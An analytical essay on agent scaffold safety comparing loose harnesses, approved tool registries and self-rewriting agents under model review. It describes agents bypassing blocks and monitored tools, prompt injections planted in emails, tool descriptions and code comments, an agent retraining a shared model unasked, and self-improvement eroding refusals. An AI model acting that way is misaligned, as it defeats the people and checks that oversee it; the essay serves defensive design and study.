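Browser Use has since narrowed what the agent may rewrite. At launch, Zunic described everything above Chrome as rewriteable. About a month later, Browser Use described a protected core and a separate file for the agent's own helpers, and the current version keeps that division. Reviewers now know where to look for new code. But Browser Use describes no mechanism that enforces the division, and the agent's instructions, as listed in skills.sh's *browser-harness* (2026), only name the file to use for edits. If nothing else protects the core, these instructions seem a weak barrier, because Zunic found in *What Happens When You Give your Agent Maximum Freedom* that agents ignored written instructions that conflicted with habits from their training.

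### Why a looser scaffold might be safer

A small scaffold has less code to get wrong. Browser Use's older library has tens of thousands of lines, and a fault in any of them can mislead both the model and anyone who reads the trace. In *Show HN*, the post that introduced the harness on Hacker News, gregpr07 gives the example of a click function that returns normally when nothing has happened on the page. The model carries on as if the click had worked, and the trace contains a click that had no effect. An agent that can see how its tools work is more likely to notice the fault.

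Counting lines overstates the saving, though, because the agent writes new code as it works. Developers can test a click function thoroughly and then use it a million times, but perhaps nobody will ever read a script that an agent writes for one upload.

Loose scaffolds also rely on tools that people already know. An engineer who has never seen the agent can read a shell command or a short Python script, but she would have to find the code for a custom tool called `resolve_case` to understand it. Anthropic and Zunic make this point about models, which learned the common tools in training, but it also applies to human reviewers. Familiarity helps less when software has to sort through ten thousand commands, because dedicated tools give that software clearer information.

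An agent with general tools may also bypass the tool that a company monitors. Zunic's team gave an agent a tool for the messaging service Slack, but the agent ignored it and wrote its own web requests. A company that checked outgoing messages only inside the Slack tool would have missed those requests.

The most persuasive safety argument for loose scaffolds is that restrictions belong in the environment rather than in the workflow. A fixed workflow restrains an agent by setting its path, which the developer has to foresee. A restriction in the environment, such as a sandbox or a withheld credential, applies to whatever code the agent writes. This matters because agents are persistent. When Browser Use's software blocked an agent from opening a local file in the browser, the agent tried ten workarounds. It was apparently trying to check how a page it had made looked, and Zunic recommends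 making such an action safe instead of adding stronger blocks. That is sensible for a harmless action, but an agent that works around a missing function may also work around a rule that someone imposed deliberately.

However, restrictions in the environment are imprecise. An agent given access to a customer's mailbox to send one message can usually send others.

### Whether the restrictions ever arrive

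One objection to "then restrict" is that developers often skip it, because an unrestricted agent can already give an impressive demonstration and restrictions take work that doesn't improve it. Lee describes teams that build an open-ended system to explore what a model can do, then ship it to customers without a list of permitted tools. Lee accepts the bitter-lesson argument and expects newer models to make most scaffold code obsolete, but still wants deployed scaffolds to deny by default. Lee thinks the freedom belongs in training and research, where failures provide useful information.

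Browser Use's record gives the objection some support. The AI Agent Index, a public database of agents, lists no approval requirements for the company's product in its entry *Browser Use*. The Index's researchers found no technical guardrails or safety evaluations, and the sandbox appeared to be recommended but not required. They may have missed unpublished measures, and the entry predates the new harness. But the harness connects to the user's own Chrome, with all the user's logins, and the user's approval covers the whole browser.

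In the Hacker News discussion, one reader posted a mock prompt injection telling the agent to transfer all the user's money. A member of the Browser Use team joked that it "would be crazy" if Claude Opus 4.7 let this happen. The model might well refuse, but that defence relies entirely on the model.

Browserbase, which sells competing browser software, agrees that direct control of the browser suits a single agent working on a single task in a sandbox. It objects to using the same design for customers. If an agent writes its own function to log in to a customer's bank, the password ends up in the text the model reads, and probably in the logs.

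Browser Use can reply that it had already restricted its own agents. Two months before the harness appeared, *How We Built Secure, Scalable Agent Sandbox Infrastructure* (Cundric, 2026) explained that the company's hosted agents run in isolated virtual machines without passwords or keys to other services. A separate service holds the credentials and makes requests for the agent. This design limits what the agent can reach but leaves it free to choose its steps. Six months later, *How We Built Secure, Scalable Agent Infrastructure with AWS Bedrock AgentCore* (Cundric) reported that the company had changed the underlying technology but kept the design. These protections come only with the hosted service, so people who connect the open-source harness to their own browsers have to supply the restrictions themselves.

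Zunic also argues that developers choose better restrictions after watching an agent work. The method is to give the agent maximum freedom in a sandbox, see what it does, and then decide what to block. In one case, an agent fetched data for 249 countries one at a time, despite instructions to do it in parallel. The developers then added a check that rejected sequential code with a clear error message, and the agent corrected itself every time. Without watching the agent, they might have kept relying on the instruction.

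Observation works well for habits like this, which appear in many runs, but it is a poor way to discover rare harms. A test sandbox contains no malicious instructions unless the developer thinks to put them there. An agent could behave well through months of observation and then encounter its first prompt injection in a customer's account. Developers need to add restrictions against that kind of harm before they give the agent real access, even if they have never seen it misbehave.

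## The case for approved tool lists

A tool registry lets the model choose the order of steps, so developers don't have to foresee every sequence that could lead to a refund. They still need to decide which actions an agent may take, such as refunding a payment or emailing a customer, and who is responsible for each tool.

### From registration to call

Many registries work with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard Anthropic introduced in late 2024 for connecting models to outside tools. An MCP server is a program that offers one or more tools. For each tool, it publishes a name, a description and an input schema, which lists the tool's inputs and their types.

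An organisation needs to know more than this to control a tool. In the hypothetical refund case, a complete entry might look like this:

| Part of the entry | Refund tool |
|---|---|
| Description | Refunds all or part of a payment to the card that made it |
| Input schema | Payment number, amount in dollars, reason |
| Owner | Payments team |
| Version | 3.2, with a fingerprint of the code |
| Credential | A key that can issue refunds but not charges |
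| Scope and rule | Allow support agents up to $100 per call; deny everything else |
| Log | Caller, inputs, result and tool version for every call |
| Revocation | The payments team can block the tool or withdraw the key |

In practice, these parts are often spread over several systems. AWS, for example, keeps the catalogue separate from the enforcement. In its Agent Registry, a publisher creates a record for a tool either by hand or by giving the address of a running MCP server, so that the registry can copy the tool definitions from that server. The record stays a draft until the publisher submits it, and a curator then approves or rejects it. Only approved records appear when employees or agents search for tools. The curator can later deprecate a record, which removes it from search. According to AWS, a logging service records every request to the registry, so an auditor can look up who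 approved what. The registry left preview on 31 August 2026, and AWS (2026) added automatic detection of agents across an organisation, which helps find agents that nobody registered.

Because the registry is a catalogue, deprecating a record doesn't by itself stop an agent that already has the tool's address from calling it. Blocking such calls is the job of the AWS gateway described earlier. When an agent requests a list of tools, the gateway returns only those that its policies could allow the agent to call in some circumstances. When the agent calls one, the gateway checks the policies again with the actual inputs, such as the size of a refund. The policies can consider who is calling and the inputs to that call, but not earlier calls, so they can cap a single refund but can't count how many refunds the agent has already made.

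Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, keeps a simpler list in its settings files. Each rule names a tool, sometimes with a pattern for its inputs, and sets whether the scaffold allows the call, asks the user or denies it. The scaffold checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first match. A rule that denies every `aws` command therefore overrides one that allows `aws s3 ls`. Anthropic stresses that the scaffold enforces these rules regardless of the model's instructions. If a rule denies a whole tool, the scaffold hides that tool from the model.

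The list can also grow while the agent works. When Claude Code asks to run `npm test`, the user can choose "don't ask again", which saves an allow rule for all later sessions in that repository. Users can switch to a mode that skips permission prompts, but Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* explains that deny rules still apply in that mode.

### What the organisation gains

The best argument for a registry is that people can review a short list of tools, but not every way an agent might use them. An agent with five tools that makes ten calls has nearly ten million possible sequences. In the refund case, the agent found a customer's second account by a route no developer had written, but the payments team could still know before launch that no call would refund more than $100 or send money to a new card.

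A registry also gives each tool an owner. If the refund tool starts returning the wrong sums, the payments team has to fix it, whichever agent called it. In a loose scaffold, the same fault might be in a script that no employee wrote or has read.

Approved tool lists work best when each tool does one kind of thing. Anthropic runs a directory of connectors, which are MCP servers that link its products to other companies' services. It rejects any connector with a catch-all tool that can both read and change data, because one permission would then cover both. Connector authors must label each tool as read-only or destructive. In Anthropic's products, read-only tools can run without confirmation, while destructive ones always prompt the user. Anthropic also rejects connectors that transfer money, which would probably exclude the refund tool. Authors agree to maintain their connector and respond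 promptly to security problems.

Approval can still involve very little checking. By default, Anthropic scans a connector automatically and lists it with a "Community" label. Reviewers test each tool only if Anthropic selects the connector for a higher "Verified" label.

A label such as "destructive" also has no effect unless the application running the agent acts on it. *When Neither Side Confirms* (2026) paired destructive tools with 25 applications and found that in 60.7% of the pairs, neither side enforced an approval step. Sixteen of the applications had no such step, and the tools' servers rarely enforced one themselves. An organisation that relies on labels therefore needs to check what its own application does with them.

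Pan and Hou describe a stricter design in *Beyond Autonomy* (2026), based on a system they run for businesses with many branches. Every action passes through a gateway that checks the form of the inputs, the user's permissions, which brand and branch the action affects, and how risky it is. Riskier calls wait for a person to review them. The gateway also refuses duplicate calls, so an agent that retried after a timeout couldn't refund the same charge twice. Pan and Hou report that the system completed 88.9% of tasks, and that 0.5% involved a risky error that nobody had reviewed. But the system also uses other models to criticise plans and verify results, so these figures don't measure the gateway's contribution alone.

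Pan and Hou say the gateway is architecturally impossible to bypass, which is true only if the agent has no other route to the company's systems.

### What an agent can reach

An agent with only narrow tools can still combine them in ways their owners may not have intended. In the refund case, the agent can list one customer's payments and send a reply to another customer. Each tool is reasonable on its own, but the agent could use them together to send the first customer's payment history to the second.

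In *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, Tallam (2026) mainly objects that existing rule systems judge each request separately, so they can miss a harmful sequence of permitted steps. Tallam proposes tracking the whole session, so that an agent that has read confidential material can no longer send messages outside the company. The proposal addresses this problem, but Tallam tested only the core of the policy software, not a complete system with a live agent.

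Reviewers can also look for dangerous combinations of tools in advance, at least while the list is short. Five tools make ten pairs, which someone could check in an afternoon, but fifty make 1,225, not counting longer sequences.

If the developer adds a shell or a code interpreter, the tool list no longer limits what the agent can do. The agent can do anything its process can do with the credentials, files and network connections available to it. In the refund case, suppose the developer keeps the capped refund tool but adds a shell on a machine that holds the payment service's key. The agent can use the key to send its own request for $400, bypassing the tool's cap.

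Rules against particular commands don't reliably limit what an agent can do. Anthropic warns that a rule against a shell command "isn't a security boundary around the program", since the agent can start the same program in another way. Similarly, rules that stop Claude Code from reading a file don't apply to a Python script that opens the file itself.

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) includes settings for Claude Code that are meant to block all web access. They deny the built-in web tools and the download commands `curl` and `wget` but allow every other shell command, so a two-line Python script could request a web page without using anything on the deny list. The settings also turn on a sandbox, which would have to stop the script.

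Like Browser Use's upload function, a tool that an agent writes for itself adds no new authority if it runs in the agent's own process with the same credentials.

But the support agent's saved script for refunding duplicate charges can make the agent harder to supervise. Suppose the trace first shows the code that compared the payments and requested the refund. A month later, it may show only `python fix_duplicate.py` and a customer number. A reviewer can't tell from that line how the script identified the duplicate payment, or whether someone has edited the file since.

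The script also remains after the conversation that produced it ends. A prompt injection in one customer's email might cause the agent to change the script to refund every recent payment. Deleting the email wouldn't undo the change, and the altered script would run for the next customer with a duplicate charge. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes the same danger for any file that an agent reloads when it starts.

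The worst case is that an account with wider permissions runs the script. Suppose the support agent's credential allows refunds of up to $100, but the finance department finds the script useful and adds it to a nightly job that uses an account with no limit. The mistake about customers who deliberately buy two licences can now cost $5,000 at a time, because the agent's code can issue refunds that the agent itself was never authorised to make. Security engineers call this kind of problem a confused deputy, meaning a program that misuses its own authority on behalf of someone who has less.

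A registry can avoid much of this without forbidding the agent to write code. The developer can put the interpreter in a sandbox with no payment key and no network access. The agent can then write a script to find likely duplicates in a list of payments, but it has to call the approved tool to refund one. The refund limit holds because the script can't reach the payment service itself.

### How lists loosen in use

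When the people who maintain a permission list are also the people it interrupts, they often loosen it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that by June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule allowing some shell commands without approval. Five percent allowed any shell command, and another 43% had rules that allowed any command starting with `python`, `node` or a similar interpreter.

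Those interpreter rules allow more than they appear to. A programmer who is tired of approving test scripts may allow `python *`, which covers any command that begins with `python`. But Python can delete files, send data over the internet and start other programs, so the rule allows nearly everything. Anthropic calls such rules "essentially equivalent" to allowing any command.

Anthropic doesn't make clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those who had written a rule. In the first case, almost everyone with a rule had effectively allowed everything. In the second, about a quarter of all users had. Either way, the problem was common and growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Also, 25% of interactive sessions started in the mode that skips permission prompts.

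Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues also report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (2026) that a "sizable minority" of Codex users on OpenAI's own staff let it run any command starting with `python` outside its sandbox. One user had permanently approved a command that starts a second Codex agent with its approvals and sandbox turned off.

Both companies published these findings while promoting automated reviewers as a replacement for approval prompts, so they had a reason to show that prompts work badly. But the evidence comes from the rules people saved, which are better evidence than their own accounts of how careful they are. Anthropic's figures don't include how many of the users also had a sandbox, which would make a broad rule much less dangerous.

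These findings apply most directly to lists that users can change during a task. A support agent's users can't raise its refund limit, because the payments team controls it. Claude Code gives companies a similar option through managed settings, which individual users can't override. This is a good reason to separate the person who wants the task finished from the person who grants permission.

Software can also suggest narrower approval rules. *Harness Engineering* (2026), a source-code study of eleven coding agents, reports that OpenCode analyses each command before saving a permanent approval. Approving one git commit allows later commits, but not every git command. However, OpenCode allows everything inside the project by default, so many actions never reach this check. Anthropic ignores very broad allow rules while its automated reviewer is on, because commands covered by those rules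 would otherwise skip the review.

### When an approved tool changes

An approval usually refers to a tool by name, but the code behind the name can change. Anthropic distinguishes between local and remote tools for this reason. A company can read a local tool's code and pin its version, which means refusing updates until someone has checked them. A remote tool runs on someone else's machine, and whoever runs it can change it at any time.

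Such changes are common. For *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), Kraishan examined all 21,643 servers in the public MCP registry and compared versions of the 8,900 that had more than one. In about 41% of these, the description, package details or address had changed, but the identifiers that users rely on had not. Most of the changed servers had a new description, which may be harmless. More seriously, 370 had moved their remote service to a different host under the same name. Kraishan thinks most of these were routine moves, but neither the registry nor the user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover. The registry also doesn't record tool definitions, so users can't check it to see when a tool starts accepting new inputs.

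Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee studied those inputs in *SchemaCaps* (2026). One example is Desktop Commander, a server with a tool that runs commands on the user's computer. In one release, the tool accepted a command and a time limit. In the next, it also let the agent choose which shell would interpret the command. Every old request still worked, so software that checked only for compatibility would not have flagged the change. But a command that a company's rules treat as safe might not be safe in a different shell.

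Ameur and colleagues compared 604 releases of 39 servers and found 580 changes that kept old requests working. Of these, 412 let the tool accept something new. Many were minor, such as an option for the number of results. The researchers judged that at least 76 changes affected what the tool could act on, where it could send data or how it ran. Most of these came from a few servers, so the study shows that the problem exists but not how common it is.

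They also examined eight products that use or scan MCP tools. They could establish how six of them behaved, and none of those six asked for approval again when a tool began to accept more inputs. The documentation for the other two mentioned no such check.

An approved list could pin each tool's full definition and ask for approval again after any change. Across the releases studied, this would have required 2,004 new approvals, including 807 for changes to titles or descriptions alone. Pinning only the inputs would have required 1,197. Ameur and colleagues propose asking only when a new version might accept something that the old one didn't, which would have reduced the number to 645. They warn that even this many requests would encourage people to approve without reading. Most users would face fewer, since few people install 39 servers, but someone who curates a company's tools might face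 them all.

Skipping the description checks is also risky, because the model reads descriptions when it decides how to use a tool. An attacker could hide a prompt injection in a description without changing the inputs.

None of these methods detects a change in what a tool does if its description and inputs stay the same. For example, a remote refund tool could start sending money to another account while still accepting a payment number, an amount and a reason. *ProbeID* (2026) addresses this by calling a tool with fixed test inputs at approval, then repeating the calls later and comparing the answers. In a simulated attack across 16 tasks, this reduced the share of corrupted results from 6.3% to 1.7%. It works best for tools that should give the same answer each time. One file-listing tool in the study changed its answer because the researchers' computer had changed, and a more sensitive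 check might have raised a false alarm. Testing a refund tool this way would also require a safe copy of the payment system, because test calls to the real one would move money.

A narrow credential helps even when nobody notices that a tool has changed. If the refund tool's key can only return money to the original card, a new version of the tool can't send it elsewhere. The key has to limit the tool's server as well as the agent. Kraishan points out that a locally installed MCP server runs with the user's own credentials and files, so a tool with two harmless inputs may still have access to everything on the user's computer. Developers can reduce this access by running the server in a sandbox and giving it a separate key that they can withdraw.

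The organisation can require self-written tools to be registered before reuse. In Pan and Hou's system, one agent drafts reusable skills based on past tasks, and a person must approve the drafts before they go into use. The duplicate-charge script could be handled the same way, with the agent submitting it to the payments team, which could test it on the case of the customer who bought two licences. If the script were approved, the team would own it, save a fixed version that the agent can't edit, and give it the same $100 limit as the refund tool. Finance would need a new approval to run the script with a larger limit.

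This rule needs enforcement too. An agent with a permanent folder can save an unregistered script and run it again tomorrow. The simplest remedy is to delete the agent's working files after each task and keep only what it has submitted. Anthropic's chat product already runs code in a container whose files last for one session. With working files deleted, temporary scripts need no registration, so reviewers don't have to read hundreds of files that nobody will use again. The drawback is that the agent has to rewrite useful code until someone approves it, and a team frustrated by slow reviews could bring back the permanent folder.

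## The case for agents that rewrite themselves under review

A tool registry can require someone to approve a saved script before the agent reuses it. Some developers would extend that rule to everything an agent keeps, including its scaffold. The agent could rewrite nearly any part of its software, but each change would have to pass a review before taking effect. If the review works, the agent can repair its own faults, and people get a record of every repair. In the most developed example, though, most of the reviewers are other models.

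### Scripts, notes and scaffold code

The support agent from the refund case could carry three kinds of change into later tasks. It could save its script for finding duplicate charges (a tool it deletes after one task doesn't count). It could keep a note, such as "customers rate us higher after a quick refund", which the scaffold adds to later prompts. Or it could edit the scaffold's code, as it did when it sent every double-charge complaint to the duplicate-charge script.

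*Safety in Self-Evolving LLM Agent Systems* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, June 2026) surveys attacks on agents that update themselves. It makes similar distinctions and warns that changes to the scaffold's code can extend to the permission checks.

Notes are the easiest to neglect because nothing crashes when one is wrong. *Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) describes a scaffold shared by three coding agents that had recorded 118 failures by mid-October. The scaffold had no automatic way to retire old lessons, and its developer pruned the rules only once, by hand.

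A high rating can also lead an agent to save a bad note. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, simulated a customer-service agent that remembered past conversations and the scores customers gave it. Its behaviour was stable until somewhere between the 50th and 60th rounds, when it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high score. It then associated refunds with high scores, and its safety on the test questions collapsed. Nobody had attacked it or changed any code. This was one simulation with ten test questions at each checkpoint, but a reviewer who read only code changes would have missed the problem.

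### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The idea of a program that rewrites itself is much older than language models. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine", which would change its own code only after proving that the change would help. In practice, nobody can prove that a change to a coding agent will help. Even a tool that seems obviously useful, such as one for running tests, may cause the model using it to make mistakes.

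Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced the proof with a test. Their system starts with one simple coding agent, which has a shell and a file editor, and repeats the following steps:

1. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those that score well and have few offspring.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs and proposes one new feature.
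3. It writes that feature into a copy of its own code, which becomes a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on ten coding tasks, and on more if it does well.
5. If the new agent runs and can still edit code, it joins the archive.

By design, an agent can join the archive even if it scores worse than its parent, since a poor version may contain an idea that proves useful later. Two of the best agent's ancestors had scored below their own parents.

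After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, which uses several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agents had learned to view files by line, replace short passages instead of whole files, and make several attempts before having a model choose the best. The improvements carried over to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that had played no part in the search. With it, the first agent scored 19% and the evolved one 59.5%.

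Later systems have gone much further. *Mendel Gödel Machine* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) lets agents learn by comparing several attempts, and it raised a small open model's score on Polyglot from 50.8% to 93.3% by changing only the scaffold. However, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a September survey, concludes that systems can keep useful changes and sometimes get better at making them, but that nobody has shown self-improvement that reliably accelerates.

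The Darwin Gödel Machine used a benchmark to select which changes to the agents' code to build on. Zhang and colleagues ran everything in sandboxes, monitored the code changes and prevented the agents from modifying the selection process, but no reviewer had to approve a change before the next agent inherited it.

### How Ouroboros reviews a change

*Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, August 2026) describes an agent that keeps its task loop, tools, prompts, memory handling and review code in a repository it can edit. A change must pass review before it becomes part of the software that runs the next task. A separate launcher and supervisor start the agent and can stop it.

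Some changes come from what the researchers call free evolution, in which improving itself is the agent's task and finishing one improvement can schedule the next. Others start when ordinary work exposes a fault and the agent decides to fix it. Both kinds go through the same steps:

1. The agent submits a diff of the changes it wants to save.
2. Ordinary code runs basic checks, for example on the version number and on size.
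3. The scaffold takes a fingerprint of the diff, a short code that changes if anything in the diff does.
4. A panel of models reviews the diff against the agent's "constitution", a document of principles and limits. If too few reviewers give a verdict, the change can't count as having passed.
5. The scaffold takes the fingerprint again, and abandons the commit if the two don't match.

The second fingerprint prevents the agent from getting approval for one change and then saving another. Any new edit also cancels the earlier review.

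The owner decides how much the agent may change. In "light" mode, it can't edit its own repository. "Advanced" mode allows ordinary edits but protects the governance files, which contain the rules for the agent's conduct and review. "Pro" mode also allows edits to protected files if they pass review. A separate setting controls whether another reviewer examines the whole repository, which could reveal a conflict between the new code and a file outside the diff. The cheaper option skips this review.

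Several controls don't depend on the panel. The spending cap sits outside the agent, and the agent's ordinary tools can't raise it. The operator can type `/panic` in a private, authenticated channel to kill every process. The supervisor reads that command before the agent does, so the agent can't argue against it. Rollback restores an earlier reviewed version without a new review.

This arrangement is firmer than Browser Use's protected core, which seemed to rely on written instructions. But the review code is in the repository that the agent edits. In pro mode, the agent could propose a looser review, and the existing reviewers would decide whether to accept it. Lin and colleagues call the general problem "optimizer–optimizee collapse", in which a safety check that is part of the system being improved becomes subject to improvement itself. The stop command and the spending cap are better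 protected because no commit to the repository should be able to change them.

### What Hope's block rate measures

The longest documented test of Ouroboros is a public agent called Hope. By 6 August 2026 it had run for 161 days and interacted with about 3,600 people through web chat, voice calls, email and four other channels. Model use had cost $110,600. People could report faults and suggest features, but Hope decided which to act on. Public messages couldn't directly trigger a commit or a shell command.

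After people noticed that Hope sometimes sent the same message twice, it traced the fault and added a check for exact duplicates, which passed review. Its long self-reviews also kept failing because it was giving the reviewers more text than they could take in, though the failures looked like a model outage. Hope fixed this by rewriting the code that selects files for review. This second repair is both useful and sensitive because it changed what later reviewers would see.

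Hope made 1,085 self-modification commits, nearly seven a day. Razzhigaev and colleagues report 1,522 reviewed attempts and a recent block rate of 63.5%. They found no case of the agent resisting shutdown. The agent once deleted nearly all of its unsaved work, and a rescue mechanism it had previously added started before the operator reset the system. Nothing suggests that the mechanism worked against the operator, but the researchers took the case as a reason to keep the power to stop the agent outside the agent.

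The block rate shows that the panel doesn't approve everything, but it doesn't show that the blocked changes were bad or that the accepted ones were good. A panel that rejected changes at random could produce the same figure. So could an agent that resubmitted each change with small corrections and had it accepted on the third try, since two of every three reviews would end in a block.

The figures also don't obviously fit together. If each commit came from one reviewed attempt, the panel blocked only about 29% of attempts. If it had blocked 63.5% throughout, about 556 changes would have passed, roughly half the number of commits. The panel may have become stricter, the agent may have begun proposing more ambitious changes, or some commits may not be counted as reviewed attempts. The paper doesn't define "recent", so readers can't tell which.

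A review gate can have a perfect block rate and still be useless, because it may block good changes along with bad ones. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) simulated software that adjusts a bank's compliance checks after a regulator reinterprets a rule. A program proposed changes, and a gate tested each one on past cases. When those cases were still labeled under the old interpretation, the gate blocked all 8,490 proposals, including the exactly correct one 470 times.

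When the gate had the right answers, it blocked 98% of proposals. None of the 144 it admitted increased errors on a separate set of cases, though it rejected the exactly correct change 25 times. Akhtyamov acknowledges that the separate cases were very similar to those the gate used, so they were an easy test. The simulation also used no language models. But Akhtyamov reports both how many harmful changes the gate admitted and how many good ones it refused, which are missing for Hope. Razzhigaev and colleagues could estimate these numbers by planting known faults among the agent's proposals and asking engineers to reread a random sample of the blocked proposals.

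Hope's register of recurring faults might be more revealing than its block rate. It lists 40 kinds of fault and 659 recurrences, but the published total doesn't separate recurrences before the repairs from those after. If most came before, the repairs worked, but if many came after, the panel was approving repairs that didn't last.

### Benchmark scores with evolution switched off

Ouroboros also did well on standard tests of agents. The comparison in each row is the strongest that Razzhigaev and colleagues give.

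| Benchmark | What it tests | Model in Ouroboros | Ouroboros | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Hard command-line tasks | Opus 5 | 86.97% (86.74% after an audit) | Claude Code with Fable 5: 83.8% |
| OSWorld-Verified | Operating a computer by its screen | Opus 5 | 90.69% | Intelligence-Indeed: 90.19% |
| CL-Bench | Learning over a series of tasks | Sonnet 4.6 | 0.2301 | Same model with the history in its prompt: 0.1960 |
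| SWE-bench Pro | Long software repairs | GPT-5.6 Luna | 58.2% | Codex, same model: 59.4% |
| GAIA | Research with tools and the web | Sonnet 5 | 78.2% | Claude Code, same model: 78.8% |

The first three were the best results reported at the time. The near-tie with Codex is on the 655 tasks left after the researchers removed every task where either agent had found the reference solution online or in the project's history. The difference of 1.2 percentage points could easily be due to chance.

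These scores come from frozen copies of Ouroboros with evolution switched off, so they don't measure an agent rewriting itself. Hope had been developing separately from those copies. The results show that a scaffold built partly by self-modification can compete with scaffolds built by large companies, but not that Hope was better in August than in February or that another month of commits would improve it.

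The Terminal-Bench comparison uses different models, so the scaffold may not explain the result. On SWE-bench Pro and GAIA, where both sides used the same model, Ouroboros had no advantage. It did have an advantage on CL-Bench, where its memory carried over between tasks while its code stayed fixed, but some stored lessons became outdated, and the agent sometimes retrieved a lesson from the wrong subject.

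### Why a commit is better than a change in weights

The best argument for Ouroboros is about review and doesn't depend on high scores. If an agent will change over time, its developers should want changes that people can read and undo. Akhtyamov points out that a bank's supervisor expects each change to have a cause, a test, an approver and a way to undo it. A commit can supply all four, because it contains the old and new lines, and developers can keep a record of the review with it.

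A change to the model's weights is much harder to examine because training adjusts huge numbers of values at once, and no reviewer can read the result line by line. Developers can restore an old copy of the whole model, but as Lin and colleagues note, they can't precisely reverse a weight update. It may be impossible to remove one bad lesson while keeping everything the model has learned since.

*Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, by the security company Irregular, describes an example from September 2026. Irregular asked a coding agent to fix an application that was giving wrong answers. The agent ran on the same open model as the application and had access to training tools. It retrained the shared model and installed the new version, although nobody had asked it to train anything. In related tests, retrained models reproduced sensitive information from their training data,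 and one stopped refusing something it had learned to refuse. Comparing the old and new weight files would have shown that they differed, but not that the model had lost a refusal.

Reviewed self-modification also compares well with a loose scaffold. Browser Use's developers discovered that the agent had added `upload_file()` after it had already used the function. Under Ouroboros's rules, an addition like that to the agent's own repository would need approval before it became part of the scaffold. An agent that is allowed to change everything but must submit each change for review could therefore leave a better record than one that is only allowed to save scripts nobody checks.

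This advantage has limits. Ouroboros can choose which models it uses, and a one-line change can send its work to a model that refuses fewer requests. A reviewer could easily read that diff but would find its effects hard to judge. In their survey, Zhou and colleagues made the same point about small architectural edits. Because the effects are hard to judge, Razzhigaev and colleagues treat model choice as an audited change. Akhtyamov adds that even a complete record of changes won't let anyone reproduce an agent's behaviour if the company hosting the model updates it.

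A commit can also be reviewable without anyone having reviewed it. An engineer who knows the code could keep up with seven commits a day, though Hope's code had reached 175,755 lines. The paper doesn't report how many commits anyone read.

### What a panel of models may miss

Razzhigaev and colleagues acknowledge that their reviewers can share blind spots with the agent. If both models learned from similar data, the reviewer may miss the agent's mistake because it would make the same one. Adding reviewers helps only if they make different mistakes. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which favours replacing human reviewers with agents, accepts this risk when the same model family writes and reviews the code. It also warns that an attacker could hide instructions to the reviewer in a code comment.

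The most worrying evidence is about changes to agents' instructions, not their code. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch*, collected 1,912 concerns that people had raised about changes to files that tell coding agents how to behave. They gave the changes and the full repositories to three AI reviewers, which found between 1.3% and 3.9% of the concerns. The reviewers did worst on whether a rule should exist. They also caught none of the 38 cases in which a file referred to something that had never existed, and one reviewer praised a file for avoiding an old folder that the project didn't have.

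The three tools rarely found the same concerns, so each added something, but together they found only 6.9% of the concerns people had noticed. For comparison, Yang and colleagues cite a test on ordinary code in which single tools found 20% to 32% of the problems and four tools together found 41.5%.

These figures probably understate what a well-designed panel could do. Yang and colleagues used each product's standard review command, and nearly a third of Codex's reviews were only a few lines long. Their scoring was strict, and some of the concerns humans raised were matters of taste. Ouroboros also gives its reviewers a constitution to apply. Still, the gap between instructions and code suggests that a panel will probably be weakest on changes to prompts and memory, where no test will fail if the reviewers miss a mistake.

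Human review is also unreliable. In the same study, about 72% of changes to instruction files received no substantive review. Compulsory review by models is better than that, as long as the owner doesn't mistake it for careful human review.

### Getting what the benchmark rewards

Zhang and colleagues warned that if a benchmark leaves out safety, self-improvement could amplify bad behaviour over successive generations. Shao and colleagues found a case of this when they used an automatic method to improve a coding agent's workflow over 20 rounds, judging it only by whether its programs worked. Before these rounds, the agent refused 36.3% of requests to write malicious software; afterwards, it refused 5.6%.

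The new workflow made three attempts at each task and picked the best. Although this looked harmless, the most complete answer to a malicious request was often the most dangerous one. In one example, the workflow chose a program that really communicated with an attacker's server over a harmless simulation. The Darwin Gödel Machine also discovered making several attempts and choosing one. Its agents did not necessarily become less safe as a result, but a coding benchmark wouldn't have shown it if they had.

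Akhtyamov's simulation had a similar result when a simpler test replaced the gate, based only on whether a change reduced the errors visible in recent cases. Staff checked every case the software flagged but only 5% of those it cleared, so the easiest way to reduce visible errors was to flag fewer cases. In 49 of 90 runs, the software ended up missing more than 10% of the cases it should have flagged, while its false alarm rate looked excellent.

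Hope doesn't evolve by competing on a benchmark, so this objection applies to it less directly. But the panel still has to approve its changes. An agent that keeps revising a blocked proposal may eventually remove the fault, or it may produce a version in which the reviewers miss the fault. In either case, the record would show a block followed by a pass.

### Flaws that later versions inherit

Once a flaw passes review, every later version may carry it. The risk is greatest for useful tools, because the agent has no reason to replace a tool that usually works.

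Lin and colleagues' survey cites the experiments by Shao and colleagues as the first evidence that agents can develop unsafe behaviour this way. In 25 test cases, an agent received a harmless task for which it might write a tool, then a similar task with a hidden danger. It might first write a tool to unpack an archive of files, for example, and then reuse it on an archive designed to overwrite a system file. Across eight models, the agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of cases on average, ranging from 56% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 76% for GPT-4o. (The paper's introduction says "over 76%", but its results put only the worst model at that level.)

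The researchers built each case around a known type of vulnerability, so the figures don't measure how often saved tools cause harm in ordinary work. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and one of them also served as the judge. In about 34% of cases the tool itself was faulty, and a good reviewer might have caught it. In another 31% the tool was sound, but the agent used it without a check that the second task required, so reviewing the code when the agent saved it would not have prevented the failure.

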